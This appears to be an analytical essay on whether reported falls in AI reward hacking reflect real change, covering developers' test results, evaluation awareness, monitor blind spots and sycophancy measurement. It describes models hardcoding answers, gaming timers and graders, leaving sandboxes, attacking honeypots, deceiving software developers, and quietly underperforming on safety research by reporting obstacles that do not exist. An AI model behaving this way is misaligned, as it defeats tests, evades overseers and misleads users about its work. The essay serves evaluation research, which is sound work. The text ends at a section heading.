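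A less obvious fix, one version of which is called inoculation prompting, is to change how the training prompt describes hacking. The developer tells the model during training that any way of passing the tests is acceptable, so a model that hacks is following instructions. This is meant to keep the model from learning a general habit of deceiving people or breaking rules. Hacking during training may not fall at all, because the aim is to stop it from spreading to other behavior. A trend trigger based on rates in training could therefore fire even though the fix was working, so rates in ordinary use would be a fairer test.

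Developers usually combine several fixes, so it is hard to tell which one worked. Anthropic changed its monitoring, environments, instructions and rewards between Sonnet 3.7 and Claude 4, and the models also differed in other ways. To separate the effects, it would have to train the same model several times, leaving out a different fix each time, which is expensive for a large model.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the revised tests

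In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reward hacked about half as much as the Claude 4 models and about a quarter as much as Sonnet 3.7. It attributed most of the reduction to more robust environments and reward structures, along with monitoring that let it react quickly to worrying trends during training.

By then Anthropic had changed the tests. It added problems to the selected coding tasks, fixed bugs that had slightly inflated the hidden-test rates, and reduced its two training environments to one. It also moved the impossible tasks out of Claude Code into a simpler harness, because parts of Claude Code had been discouraging models from cheating. Anthropic published new rates for the older models on the changed tests, so the comparison doesn't rely on the May figures. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other five.

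| Model | Coding tasks, classifier | Coding tasks, hidden tests | Impossible tasks, no extra instructions | Impossible tasks, told not to hardcode | Training environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 64% | 41% | 85% | 85% | 54% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4 | 16% | 6% | 85% | 30% | 15% | 30.4% |
| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 5% | 70% | 28% | 13% | 26.0% |
| Opus 4.1 | 14% | 7% | 80% | 45% | 10% | 31.2% |
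| Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 1% | 53% | 20% | 2% | 15.4% |

The averages support the claim about Sonnet 4.5. Its rate is half that of the two Opus models and about a quarter of Sonnet 3.7's, though only 41% below Sonnet 4's. The improvement is uneven across tasks. Cheating almost disappeared on the selected coding tasks, but Sonnet 4.5 still cheated in more than half of its attempts at the impossible tasks when it wasn't told not to. Anthropic wrote that the model was half as likely as its predecessors to hack the impossible tasks by default, but its own figures show a fall of 24% to 38%.

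The previous fall is also smaller in the revised tests. From Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, the average rate fell by 54% instead of the 67% reported in May. On impossible tasks without extra instructions, the fall disappeared, with both models cheating 85% of the time. Anthropic advised readers to rely on comparisons between models, which it said had not changed, rather than on the absolute rates. Sonnet 3.7 is still clearly the worst of the five models overall, but its comparison with Opus 4 on impossible tasks without extra instructions did change. The most likely explanation is that Claude Code's built-in guidance had restrained Opus 4 much more than Sonnet 3.7, which fits Opus 4's better record of following instructions.

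Opus 4.1, released between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, is an exception to what Anthropic called a consistent reduction in reward hacking over its recent releases. When told not to hardcode answers, Opus 4.1 cheated on 45% of the impossible tasks, up from 30% for Opus 4. Its average rate of reward hacking was also slightly higher. A 4-percentage-point rise as the trigger would have been met on the impossible tasks but not on the average. The figures don't include the number of attempts, so it is unclear whether chance could explain the rise.

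The choice of coding tasks probably favors Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic added problems on which Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had tended to cheat but none on which Sonnet 4.5 was especially likely to cheat. The 1% rate is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat in the ways its predecessors were known to, but weaker evidence that it hadn't developed new ways of cheating.

Anthropic found signs of new reward hacks in Sonnet 4.5. The model's more common hacks included writing tests that checked a stand-in for the real program, and working around a bug instead of fixing it. In internal use, the model could also be overconfident and not critical enough of its own code. Anthropic had no test that reliably measured this subtler behavior, but it saw no reason in user reports to think the problem was worse than in earlier models.

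### The 2026 Claude models

Anthropic introduced another version of the impossible-tasks test with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, again giving models tools similar to Claude Code's. It later used this version to compare Opus 4.6 with Claude Mythos Preview, and reported that Mythos Preview hacked less than all its predecessors, both with and without instructions against hacking. Anthropic gives no rates in the text and describes them as "slightly lower" in the chart caption.

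The numbers come from *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview results. The technology site All Things How reports rates for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterward.

| Model | No extra instructions | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 cheated by default at the same rate as Opus 4.6, but it was much better at stopping when told to. Its default rate was higher than Mythos Preview's, so whether the rate rose depends on which model it is compared with.

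These differences may also be too small for the test to establish. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be if each model made 40 attempts. On that assumption, the fall from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 7.5 ± 21.5 points without instructions and 17.5 ± 19.5 points with them, so chance could explain either. Opus 4.7's improvement with instructions is more convincing, at 25 ± 18 points. Comparing the models task by task might narrow these ranges. Without doing so, a developer would need about 670 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 45% to 37.5%.

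The figures also can't extend the 2025 series, because they come from a different version of the test. With instructions against hacking, Sonnet 4.5 cheated on 20% of the impossible tasks in September 2025, and Opus 4.6 cheated on 37.5% in February 2026. The 17.5-point difference may not reflect a rise in cheating, since the test version changed too.

Mythos Preview improved more on a test of ordinary computer use, in which a model works through a graphical interface and can't complete the task the way the user asked. For example, a user asks it to forward an email that doesn't exist. The model should tell the user, but it can hack the task by inventing an email and forwarding that. According to *Reward Hacking*, Mythos Preview hacked 13.3% of these tasks with neutral instructions, compared with 24.0% for Opus 4.6. Instructions against hacking lowered Mythos Preview's rate to 3.8%, but Opus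 4.6's rate was higher with them, at 31.6%.

Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that *Reward Hacking* describes as new to Anthropic's models. In a test of how much it could speed up a training program, it moved the main computation into a part of the program that the timer did not cover. In a forecasting test, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on that data. Anthropic also found that, during training, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions and download useful data in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. None of these cases would affect the hacking rate on impossible coding tasks.

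The largest decline reported for recent Claude models comes from a different test. Anthropic gave models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computer environment meant to contain the model. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by leaving the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the share of scenarios in which each model used login details or files from outside it.

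| Model | Rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With this many scenarios, the falls from 39% to 21% and from 21% to 3.1% are very unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, which is 0.2 ± 1.1 points if the scenarios are independent. The improvement in Mythos 5.2 is therefore 85% if the reference model is the last Mythos, but almost zero if it is the last Opus. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 both came out in September 2026, so most of the improvement appeared between two models released within weeks of each other. The scenarios test only one kind of cheating. The low rates also call for caution because Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which the next section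 discusses.

Anthropic has also delegated some of the repair work to AI. In August 2026 it reported that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research tasks, had reduced all ten of the failures they were given as targets, though not necessarily eliminated them. If such systems can quickly reduce any failure that a developer can measure, it becomes easier for the developer to keep a promise to investigate a rise, but also easier to lower the measured rate without learning why it rose. A commitment should therefore require the developer to explain the cause as well as reduce the rate.

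### OpenAI's anti-scheming training and later models

OpenAI and Apollo Research published a clearer test of a single fix in 2025. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). The rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

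Each rate fell by about 97%. This comparison isolates the effect of training better than one between generations, because it starts with the same model before and after the training. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, differs from Sonnet 4 in many ways besides Anthropic's fix. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can reduce the behavior, although it doesn't show that OpenAI's next public model behaved better. Apollo's involvement gives the result some independence, but Apollo was a partner in the project, not an outside auditor.

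Covert action also overlaps only partly with reward hacking. A model that openly hardcodes a test answer has hacked the reward without hiding anything, and a model may mislead a user when there is no score to gain. The same training could reduce one behavior more than the other, so a developer that wants to cite this result to support a reward-hacking commitment should also measure reward hacking before and after the training.

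OpenAI's claims about its 2026 models are harder to turn into a trend. Its claim that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, is too general to show whether a particular trigger should have fired. The rise in omitted obstacles from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is more specific, but it concerns honest reporting rather than reward hacking.

### What outside testers have found

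Independent results support some of these declines better than others. The Reward Hacking Benchmark, published in May 2026, recorded a reward hacking rate of 0% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. This fits Anthropic's report that Sonnet 4.5 rarely cheated on the company's coding tasks. But Sonnet 4.5's rate alone doesn't show how much it improved on Sonnet 4.

It is also far from the 53% that Anthropic reported for Sonnet 4.5 on impossible tasks. The two results need not conflict. Anthropic's test removes every honest way to succeed, so a model can only cheat or give up. A model may cheat often under those conditions and very rarely when it has a fair chance. For the same reason, neither figure is a good estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated real users.

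Timing limits how useful such a check can be. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 when the benchmark covering them came out. Even if the benchmark had shown that the reported decline was false, the finding would have come too late to affect either release. An outside check can affect a release only if testers get the model beforehand or the developer has agreed to act on later results.

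In Anthropic's tests on impossible tasks, cheating fell or stayed level from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, but outside evaluations of the Claude models of early 2026 found increases. On SWE-bench Pro, Cursor found signs of much more cheating by Opus 4.8 than by Opus 4.6, and Scale AI's audit found a steep rise from Opus 4.7 to Claude Fable 5. Those increases came largely from models looking up existing solutions, whereas Anthropic's test had no solutions to look up. Fixes that teach a model not to hardcode answers may do little to stop it from searching for them, so developers need separate rates for hardcoding and searching.

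The declines later in 2026 have better support. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so it is reasonable to compare their test results. Anthropic's sandbox rate fell by almost half from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. Scale AI found an even larger fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and another from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, though reduced access to the answers may explain both of Scale AI's results.

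Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's reward-hacking results, as reported by UA.News, and Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 also scored very close to each other in Anthropic's sandbox test. This agreement makes it less likely that the low sandbox rates are specific to Anthropic's test, but it cannot confirm the decline from Mythos 5.1.

The table below lists each reported decline alongside the outside evidence. "None apparent" means that no independent before-and-after test of those models seems to have been published.

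| Reported decline | Who measured it | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: down 67% and 69% | Anthropic | None apparent |
| Claude 4 models to Sonnet 4.5: down by about half | Anthropic | Partial: 0% on the Reward Hacking Benchmark, with no measured fall |
| o3 after anti-scheming training: 13% to 0.4% | OpenAI and Apollo Research | Partial: Apollo took part in the study |
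| o4-mini after anti-scheming training: 8.7% to 0.3% | OpenAI and Apollo Research | Partial: Apollo took part in the study |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, impossible coding tasks: 45.0% to 37.5%, or 37.5% to 20.0% with instructions | Anthropic | None apparent |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, impossible coding tasks with instructions: 37.5% to 12.5% | Anthropic | None apparent |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, leaving the sandbox: 39% to 21% | Anthropic | Partial: Scale AI found a fall on another test, without equal access |
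| Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2, leaving the sandbox: 21% to 3.1% | Anthropic | Partial: Gray Swan found a low rate for Fable 5.2, with no measured fall |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra: "better aligned", with no single rate | OpenAI | Partial: Scale AI found a fall in cheating, without equal access |
| Ten failures targeted by automated researchers: all mitigated | Anthropic | None apparent |

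## Checking whether a decline reflects a lasting change

A lower rate of reward hacking may mean that the new model is less inclined to cheat. It may also mean that the tasks have become easy enough to solve without cheating, that the model recognizes the test, or that it now misbehaves in a way the test doesn't count. A change in the harness or in access to the answers can lower the rate too. Bridge runs can reveal the effect of such a change, but they can't rule out the other explanations, which may apply even when both models take the same test.

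### Cheating that moves to harder tasks

Models cheat most when they have no honest way to succeed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested coding agents on 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder that also held some of the test cases and the script that checked the solution. An agent could cheat by hardcoding the answers, reading them from the test file or editing the script. Nine problems had faulty tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several correct answers. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, hardcoded answers in four of those nine problems and in one of the other 145.

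Better models get stuck less often on a fixed set of tasks, so the measured cheating rate can fall even if each new model is just as likely as the last to cheat when it is stuck. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. The old model can solve 60 honestly and cheats on 30% of the other 40, or 12 tasks. The new model can solve 90 honestly and cheats on 30% of the other 10, or 3 tasks. The measured rate falls from 12% to 3%.

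Gabor and colleagues compared ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in one shared harness and found no significant trend in reward hacking over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, the rate fell with later releases. However, that series starts with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated unusually often on the problems with sound tests, so part of the fall comes from the high starting point. Models that solved more of the problems generally cheated less, so Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks.

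A developer can check whether cheating has only moved to harder tasks by matching the difficulty of the tasks to each model. It first runs each model several times on the test with the shortcuts removed, to measure how often the model solves each task honestly. It then picks a set of tasks that the old model solves 10% to 30% of the time and a harder set that the new model solves equally often, with the same kinds of shortcut in both. Finally, it restores the shortcuts and runs each model on its own set. If cheating has only moved to harder tasks, the two models will cheat at about the same rate.

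Reward hacking on Anthropic's impossible tasks fell from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Easier tasks can't explain this decline, because no model can solve these tasks honestly and they are therefore equally impossible for both models.

A cyber test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) offers stronger evidence. In ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, a model has to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a secret string that proves it succeeded. OpenAI added a trap, called a honeypot, to some of the hardest exercises by planting a second copy of the flag in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

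Astra solved the assigned exercise in only 1.3% of runs, so it was stuck almost every time and still didn't take the shortcut. Easier tasks therefore can't explain this fall either. But Astra may have recognized the shortcut as a trap.

### Models that recognize the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves better when it notices a test will have a lower rate of reward hacking or sycophancy in the test than in ordinary use. If each generation gets better at noticing tests, the measured rate can fall from one release to the next even if behavior in ordinary use stays the same.

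Critics raised this possibility as soon as OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The news site Transformer replied that the most important evidence for that claim was questionable, because Astra might have behaved well only to pass the tests. It quoted Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt was not encouraged to see several specific misbehaviors drop from a high rate to about zero. He thought this was a sign of "whack-a-mole", meaning OpenAI had suppressed individual problems without fixing their cause. Other critics argued that a fall to zero is worse news than a partial fall if it happens exactly where a misbehaving model would expect to get caught.

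The table below compares the two models on several tests. The last row comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, as reported in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The other rows come from OpenAI's system card.

| What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the honeypot in the cyber test | 55.4% | 0% |
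| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a refused command | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Causes unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Misbehaves severely in replayed staff tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completes an unauthorized attack in a simulated cyber exercise | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first two rows support Greenblatt's reading. OpenAI based both tests on the Hugging Face attack, in which its agents also coordinated through a message board. Both rates fell to zero, while the rate in the replayed staff tasks, which are closer to ordinary work, fell by only about half. The third row fits his reading less well because OpenAI wrote that test after it finished training Astra.

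The last row is hard to reconcile with either side. AISI modeled its test on real cases of AI systems attacking open-source software. It gave models difficult cyber exercises with what looked like accidental internet access. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive the software's developers, or made useful contributions to win their trust before submitting malicious code. The rate more than quadrupled, though it should have fallen whether OpenAI had made Astra generally more respectful of limits or had trained away whatever resembled the summer's incidents.

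Astra may have attacked more often because it doubted that the exercise was real. OpenAI reports that Astra often considered this possibility in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and sometimes pointed out actual flaws in the simulation. A model that believes nobody can get hurt may do things it would otherwise avoid, so evaluation awareness can raise a measured rate as well as lower it. But AISI warned against dismissing the result on these grounds, because models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

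### How OpenAI amended its system card

OpenAI amended the system card on September 9, six days after publishing it. The company said it had developed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face attack, but had not built training environments to target the test or reproduce the attack. Its training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and the honeypot was meant to show whether the effects of that training carried over. OpenAI added that finding no failures in a test doesn't establish that a model will follow every restriction elsewhere.

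OpenAI also rewrote its account of evaluation awareness. It now emphasizes that it measures only "verbalized metagaming", which is reasoning in the chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It calls it "oversight gaming" when the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test. For example, a model is metagaming if it notes that a grader will check for the flag and then carries on as before. It is also gaming oversight if it leaves the honeypot alone because it thinks it is a trap.

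The change log doesn't mention the critics, but the amendments address part of their case. If OpenAI's account is right, Astra did not simply memorize the correct response to this test. It may still have recognized the honeypot without writing that down.

Recognizing a test doesn't always stop a model from misbehaving. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned partly about how the honeypot was constructed, while Astra reasoned largely about whether the task was intentionally impossible. Sol still attacked the honeypot in more than half of its runs.

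### How much awareness could explain

Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra for deception and sabotage and concluded that low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and across the tests Astra often voiced awareness of being tested. It did so in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at maximum effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the first of those settings.

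That is a reason to distrust a fall measured by such tests, but not evidence that the fall is false. The replayed staff tasks allow a rough estimate of how much awareness would be needed to explain a fall. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had both models continue from there. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then looked for severe misbehavior, such as disabling a monitoring system or uploading private data to an unapproved service. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, a fall of 53% that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

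Suppose both models behave perfectly whenever they recognize a test, and are otherwise equally prone to misbehave. If the old model recognizes a share a of the tests and the new one a share b, the ratio of the new rate to the old is

(1 − b) ÷ (1 − a)

Sol voiced awareness in 2.8% of the replayed tasks, so a is 0.028. b would have to be about 0.55 for the ratio to be 34 ÷ 73. Astra voiced awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, so it would have had to recognize roughly another 45% of them without writing it down.

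OpenAI also compared the models on only those tasks where neither voiced awareness of being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the fall. Astra also seems unlikely to have silently recognized enough of the tests to explain it, because the tasks were drawn from real work. Silent recognition is more plausible in a contrived test like Apollo's, where Astra voiced awareness about half the time.

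There is a serious possibility that Astra recognizes tests without saying so, because it can do much more without writing its reasoning down than earlier models could. Transformer reports that AISI found Astra could solve, without written reasoning, math problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. A low rate of voiced awareness is therefore weaker evidence that such a model rarely recognizes tests. A trend in that rate can also mislead, because the rate may fall when a model merely stops mentioning its suspicions.

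Evaluation awareness has risen so far. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, reports more signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra, and reports that the newer model is better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Claude Mythos 5.2's low rate of leaving the sandbox may also reflect the model recognizing that it was being tested. Anthropic could check this by recalculating the rate without the runs in which the model voiced suspicion.

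A stronger check uses tests that are hard to distinguish from real work. OpenAI tested the realism of its replayed tasks by showing GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of transcripts, one original and one replayed by Astra, and asking which was real. Sol picked the replayed one 42.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That is a good result, but Astra might notice clues that Sol missed. The best evidence would be the rate in use after release, measured with the same monitor for both models and adjusted for differences in the tasks people give them.

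### When the monitor sees less

A measured rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases that the monitor catches. If a monitor catches 80% of the old model's misbehavior and 40% of the new model's, the measured rate will halve even if both models misbehave equally often.

This could have affected the results on the replayed staff tasks, because OpenAI identified misbehavior in them by judging the chain of thought. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. In one test, telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the 53% fall might come from missed cases.

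To test whether a decline comes mainly from less revealing reasoning, a developer can have a judge label both models' actions without seeing their reasoning. If the decline is just as large, the main cause must be something else. This test works best for conspicuous misbehavior, such as deleting data or attacking a server. OpenAI warns that it can be hard to tell from actions alone whether a failure was deliberate or an honest mistake. For subtler cases, the developer could have people examine a sample of each model's runs in detail and measure what share of the misbehavior the monitor caught.

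### Misbehavior that changes form

Training that penalizes one misbehavior may shift a model toward another that the training doesn't penalize. The count for the first then falls, but evaluators may not be counting the second.

In their coding tests, Gabor and colleagues found more misaligned behavior just outside their definition of reward hacking than within it. Claude Sonnet 4, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, hardcoded answers in 2.1% of the 145 problems with sound tests. In another 20.7%, it wrote what they call a heuristic solution, such as a program that solved small cases properly and returned a fixed guess for large ones. They counted these solutions as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking. If a later model replaced all its hardcoding with heuristic solutions, the rate of reward hacking would fall to zero, but users would still get code that didn't solve the problem.

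OpenAI's replayed tasks show a possible small shift from some kinds of misbehavior to another. Astra received low-severity flags in 13.62% of tasks, compared with 19.46% for Sol. Flags for reward hacking and deception were among those that fell, but flags for searching for login credentials became more frequent. Since the total fell by almost six percentage points, most of the improvement can't have been a shift between tracked categories. It could still include a shift to behavior OpenAI didn't track, though the company had increased the number of categories from 6 to 11.

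Another candidate is GPT-6.2 Astra's greater tendency to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A summary alignment score would have hidden this change. Researchers could already measure this kind of omission, because it falls under the covert actions that OpenAI and Apollo Research counted in their work on scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports such actions in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's own models.

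A model can also stop overstepping its limits by doing less work. OpenAI's Saachi Jain, in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, described the trade-off in the canceled GPT-6.1 Astra as finding the line between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". A developer that measured only one of these failures, overstepping or laziness, would count a shift to the other as progress.

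### Astra's covert underperformance

OpenAI found the clearest example of an uncounted problem in its own research. On November 4, 2026, the company reported that Astra sometimes did less than it could on AI safety research without telling the user. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI first noticed the problem on August 20, two weeks before it released the model. Researchers had found Astra adding needless preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher made no progress on a project for days, then progressed quickly after switching to another model.

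To measure the effect, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. OpenAI used a hidden checklist to measure how much of the work Astra completed. According to the report, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the checklist when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capability research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

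Open refusals explain little of this gap. IT之家 gives the size of the gap after OpenAI removed different kinds of run.

| Runs included | Gap in work completed |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without stated decisions to hold back | 4.7 points |
| Also without any ethical doubt in the reasoning | 0.75 points |

The second and third rows differ little, so a monitor looking for stated decisions to hold back would have missed nearly all of the problem. In most of the original sessions, OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment. The gap nearly closed only after OpenAI also removed runs in which Astra had expressed even brief ethical doubt.

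This suggests that doubts about the research are connected with the poor work, though it doesn't prove that they cause it. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, suggested that Astra may consider the tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly (quoted by thezvi). That would fit OpenAI's finding that the gap grew by half when the instructions told the model to be careful. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, but it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the chain of thought.

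IT之家 reports that the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also found that one automatic grader, in some tests, rated quietly holding back above openly refusing or doing the whole task. Such a grader could train a model to hold back without saying so, but OpenAI hasn't established that this one caused the problem.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI's work against cheating made Astra underperform, but the case shows that a model can improve on tests of cheating while a new problem develops during the same training. A trigger based on rising rates of reward hacking would not have fired. OpenAI published its report eleven weeks after first noticing the problem, nearly long enough for two more releases at six-week intervals.

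Checking for a change of form therefore means measuring how much work the model completes, how often it refuses openly and how accurately it reports what it did. Some of the tasks should come in matched pairs like OpenAI's, because a drop confined to one subject hardly affects an overall average. People should also read a random sample of transcripts without a list of known misbehaviors to look for. If a misbehavior occurs in 2% of runs, reading 150 transcripts gives them a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In OpenAI's internal use, Astra explicitly decided to hold back without telling the user in 0.25% of safety-related tasks. For a misbehavior that rare, they would need to read about 1,200 transcripts to have the same chance.

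### When the rate and the danger come apart

A fall in reward hacking is reassuring about more serious misalignment only if that misalignment falls too. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) shows experimentally that one can change without the other.

The researchers started with a model that had been pretrained to predict text but not yet trained as an assistant. They taught it several ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real Anthropic training environments where those cheats worked. One cheat made the test program exit early with the code that signals success, so the model earned the reward without passing the tests.

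The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims, none of which the training had ever rewarded. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Next they gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. It behaved well in tests that resembled chats, but was still misaligned in agentic tests, where it used tools and carried out tasks. A developer that looked only at the chat results would have reported a large, real fall in misbehavior but missed that the model was still misaligned as an agent.

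Another version of the experiment used inoculation prompting, which gave the model permission to cheat during training. The model cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

Two models can therefore cheat equally often in training and pose very different dangers. A rise in reward hacking is a good reason to test for sabotage and deception, but the size of the rise is a poor predictor of what those tests will find, and a fall does not justify skipping them. The developer should also record how its training prompts describe cheating, because changing those prompts can alter what a given rate means.

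MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately taught the model to cheat and chose environments where it could, so their experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary development. They also found that preventing the cheating from the start kept the wider misbehavior from developing. A decline can therefore still be good news if it comes from training that never rewarded the hack. It is less reassuring if the developer let the model learn to cheat and then trained it to behave in the situations the test covers.

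### The checks in order of cost

A developer doesn't have to run every check after every fall. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What it requires | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recount saved runs by type of misbehavior, work completed and voiced awareness | A judge model | Change of form, and part of test recognition |
| Label the saved runs from actions alone | A second pass by the judge | Less revealing reasoning |
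| Read a random sample without a checklist | Several days of staff time | New kinds of misbehavior |
| Match tasks to each model's ability | New runs with shortcuts closed and open | Move to harder tasks |
| Replay real work with both models | Usage records and simulated tools | Test recognition |
| Test for sabotage and deception in agentic tasks | A separate set of tests, preferably from outsiders | Rate and danger coming apart |
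| Retrain the model without the fix | Another training run | Whether the fix caused the fall |

The first three use transcripts the developer already has, so it could run these checks for every release. The next three are worth the effort when a developer wants to cite the fall as evidence that a model is safe, or to end restrictions that an earlier rise triggered. A developer could try the same fix on a smaller model instead of retraining a frontier model.

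None of these checks shows that a decline will last. To find out, the developer has to test later models, including on tasks written after the fix.

### Whether a fall should lower the reference value

After the rate falls, the developer has to decide whether to measure the next rise from the old rate or the new one. As with any fixed reference model, measuring from the old rate would let the rate climb all the way back to that level without requiring the developer to act.

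If a trigger only requires an investigation, the developer should lower the reference rate as soon as the measured rate falls. If the fall is real, the lower reference allows the trigger to catch a later rise that would reverse it. If the rate fell only because the earlier model recognized the test, a later, more realistic test may produce a sudden rise and set off the trigger. That rise would not reflect a real worsening between models, but the investigation would still be useful because it could reveal that the earlier fall was false.

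A trigger that delays or restricts a release needs more caution, because a false rise would hold the release back needlessly. Before lowering the reference rate for such a trigger, the developer could wait until the checks for difficulty and test recognition have confirmed the fall. But a lower reference makes the commitment stricter, so the developer would also have a motive to put off those checks. One remedy is to require any developer that publicly cites a fall as progress to adopt the lower rate as its reference.

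A doubling rule can't use a measured rate of zero as its reference, because a single case in the next model would trigger it. The developer could instead use the upper end of the 95% interval. GPT-6 Astra cheated on none of the 96 SWE-bench Pro tasks it passed in Scale AI's audit, which gives an upper limit of 3.8%. With that reference, a later model would trigger the rule at a rate of about 7.7%.

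## Applying a trend trigger to sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to count than reward hacking. A tester can often prove that a model cheated by finding hardcoded answers in the code it wrote. But a model that changes its answer when a user objects may be right to do so, and a user may deserve a compliment. To calculate a rate of sycophancy, the tester first has to decide what the right replies would have been, and people disagree about that on many personal questions.

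A pass/fail check can also miss sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) describes a user who claims to have invented a color called "Blellow" and asks a model to call it a breakthrough. The model did so and called the user a visionary. A judge model gave this reply the worst possible score for sycophancy, but the reply passed a check for compliance with harmful requests because the user had asked for nothing harmful. About 94% of the mildly or moderately sycophantic replies in Keough's tests passed the same check.

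### Four ways to measure sycophancy

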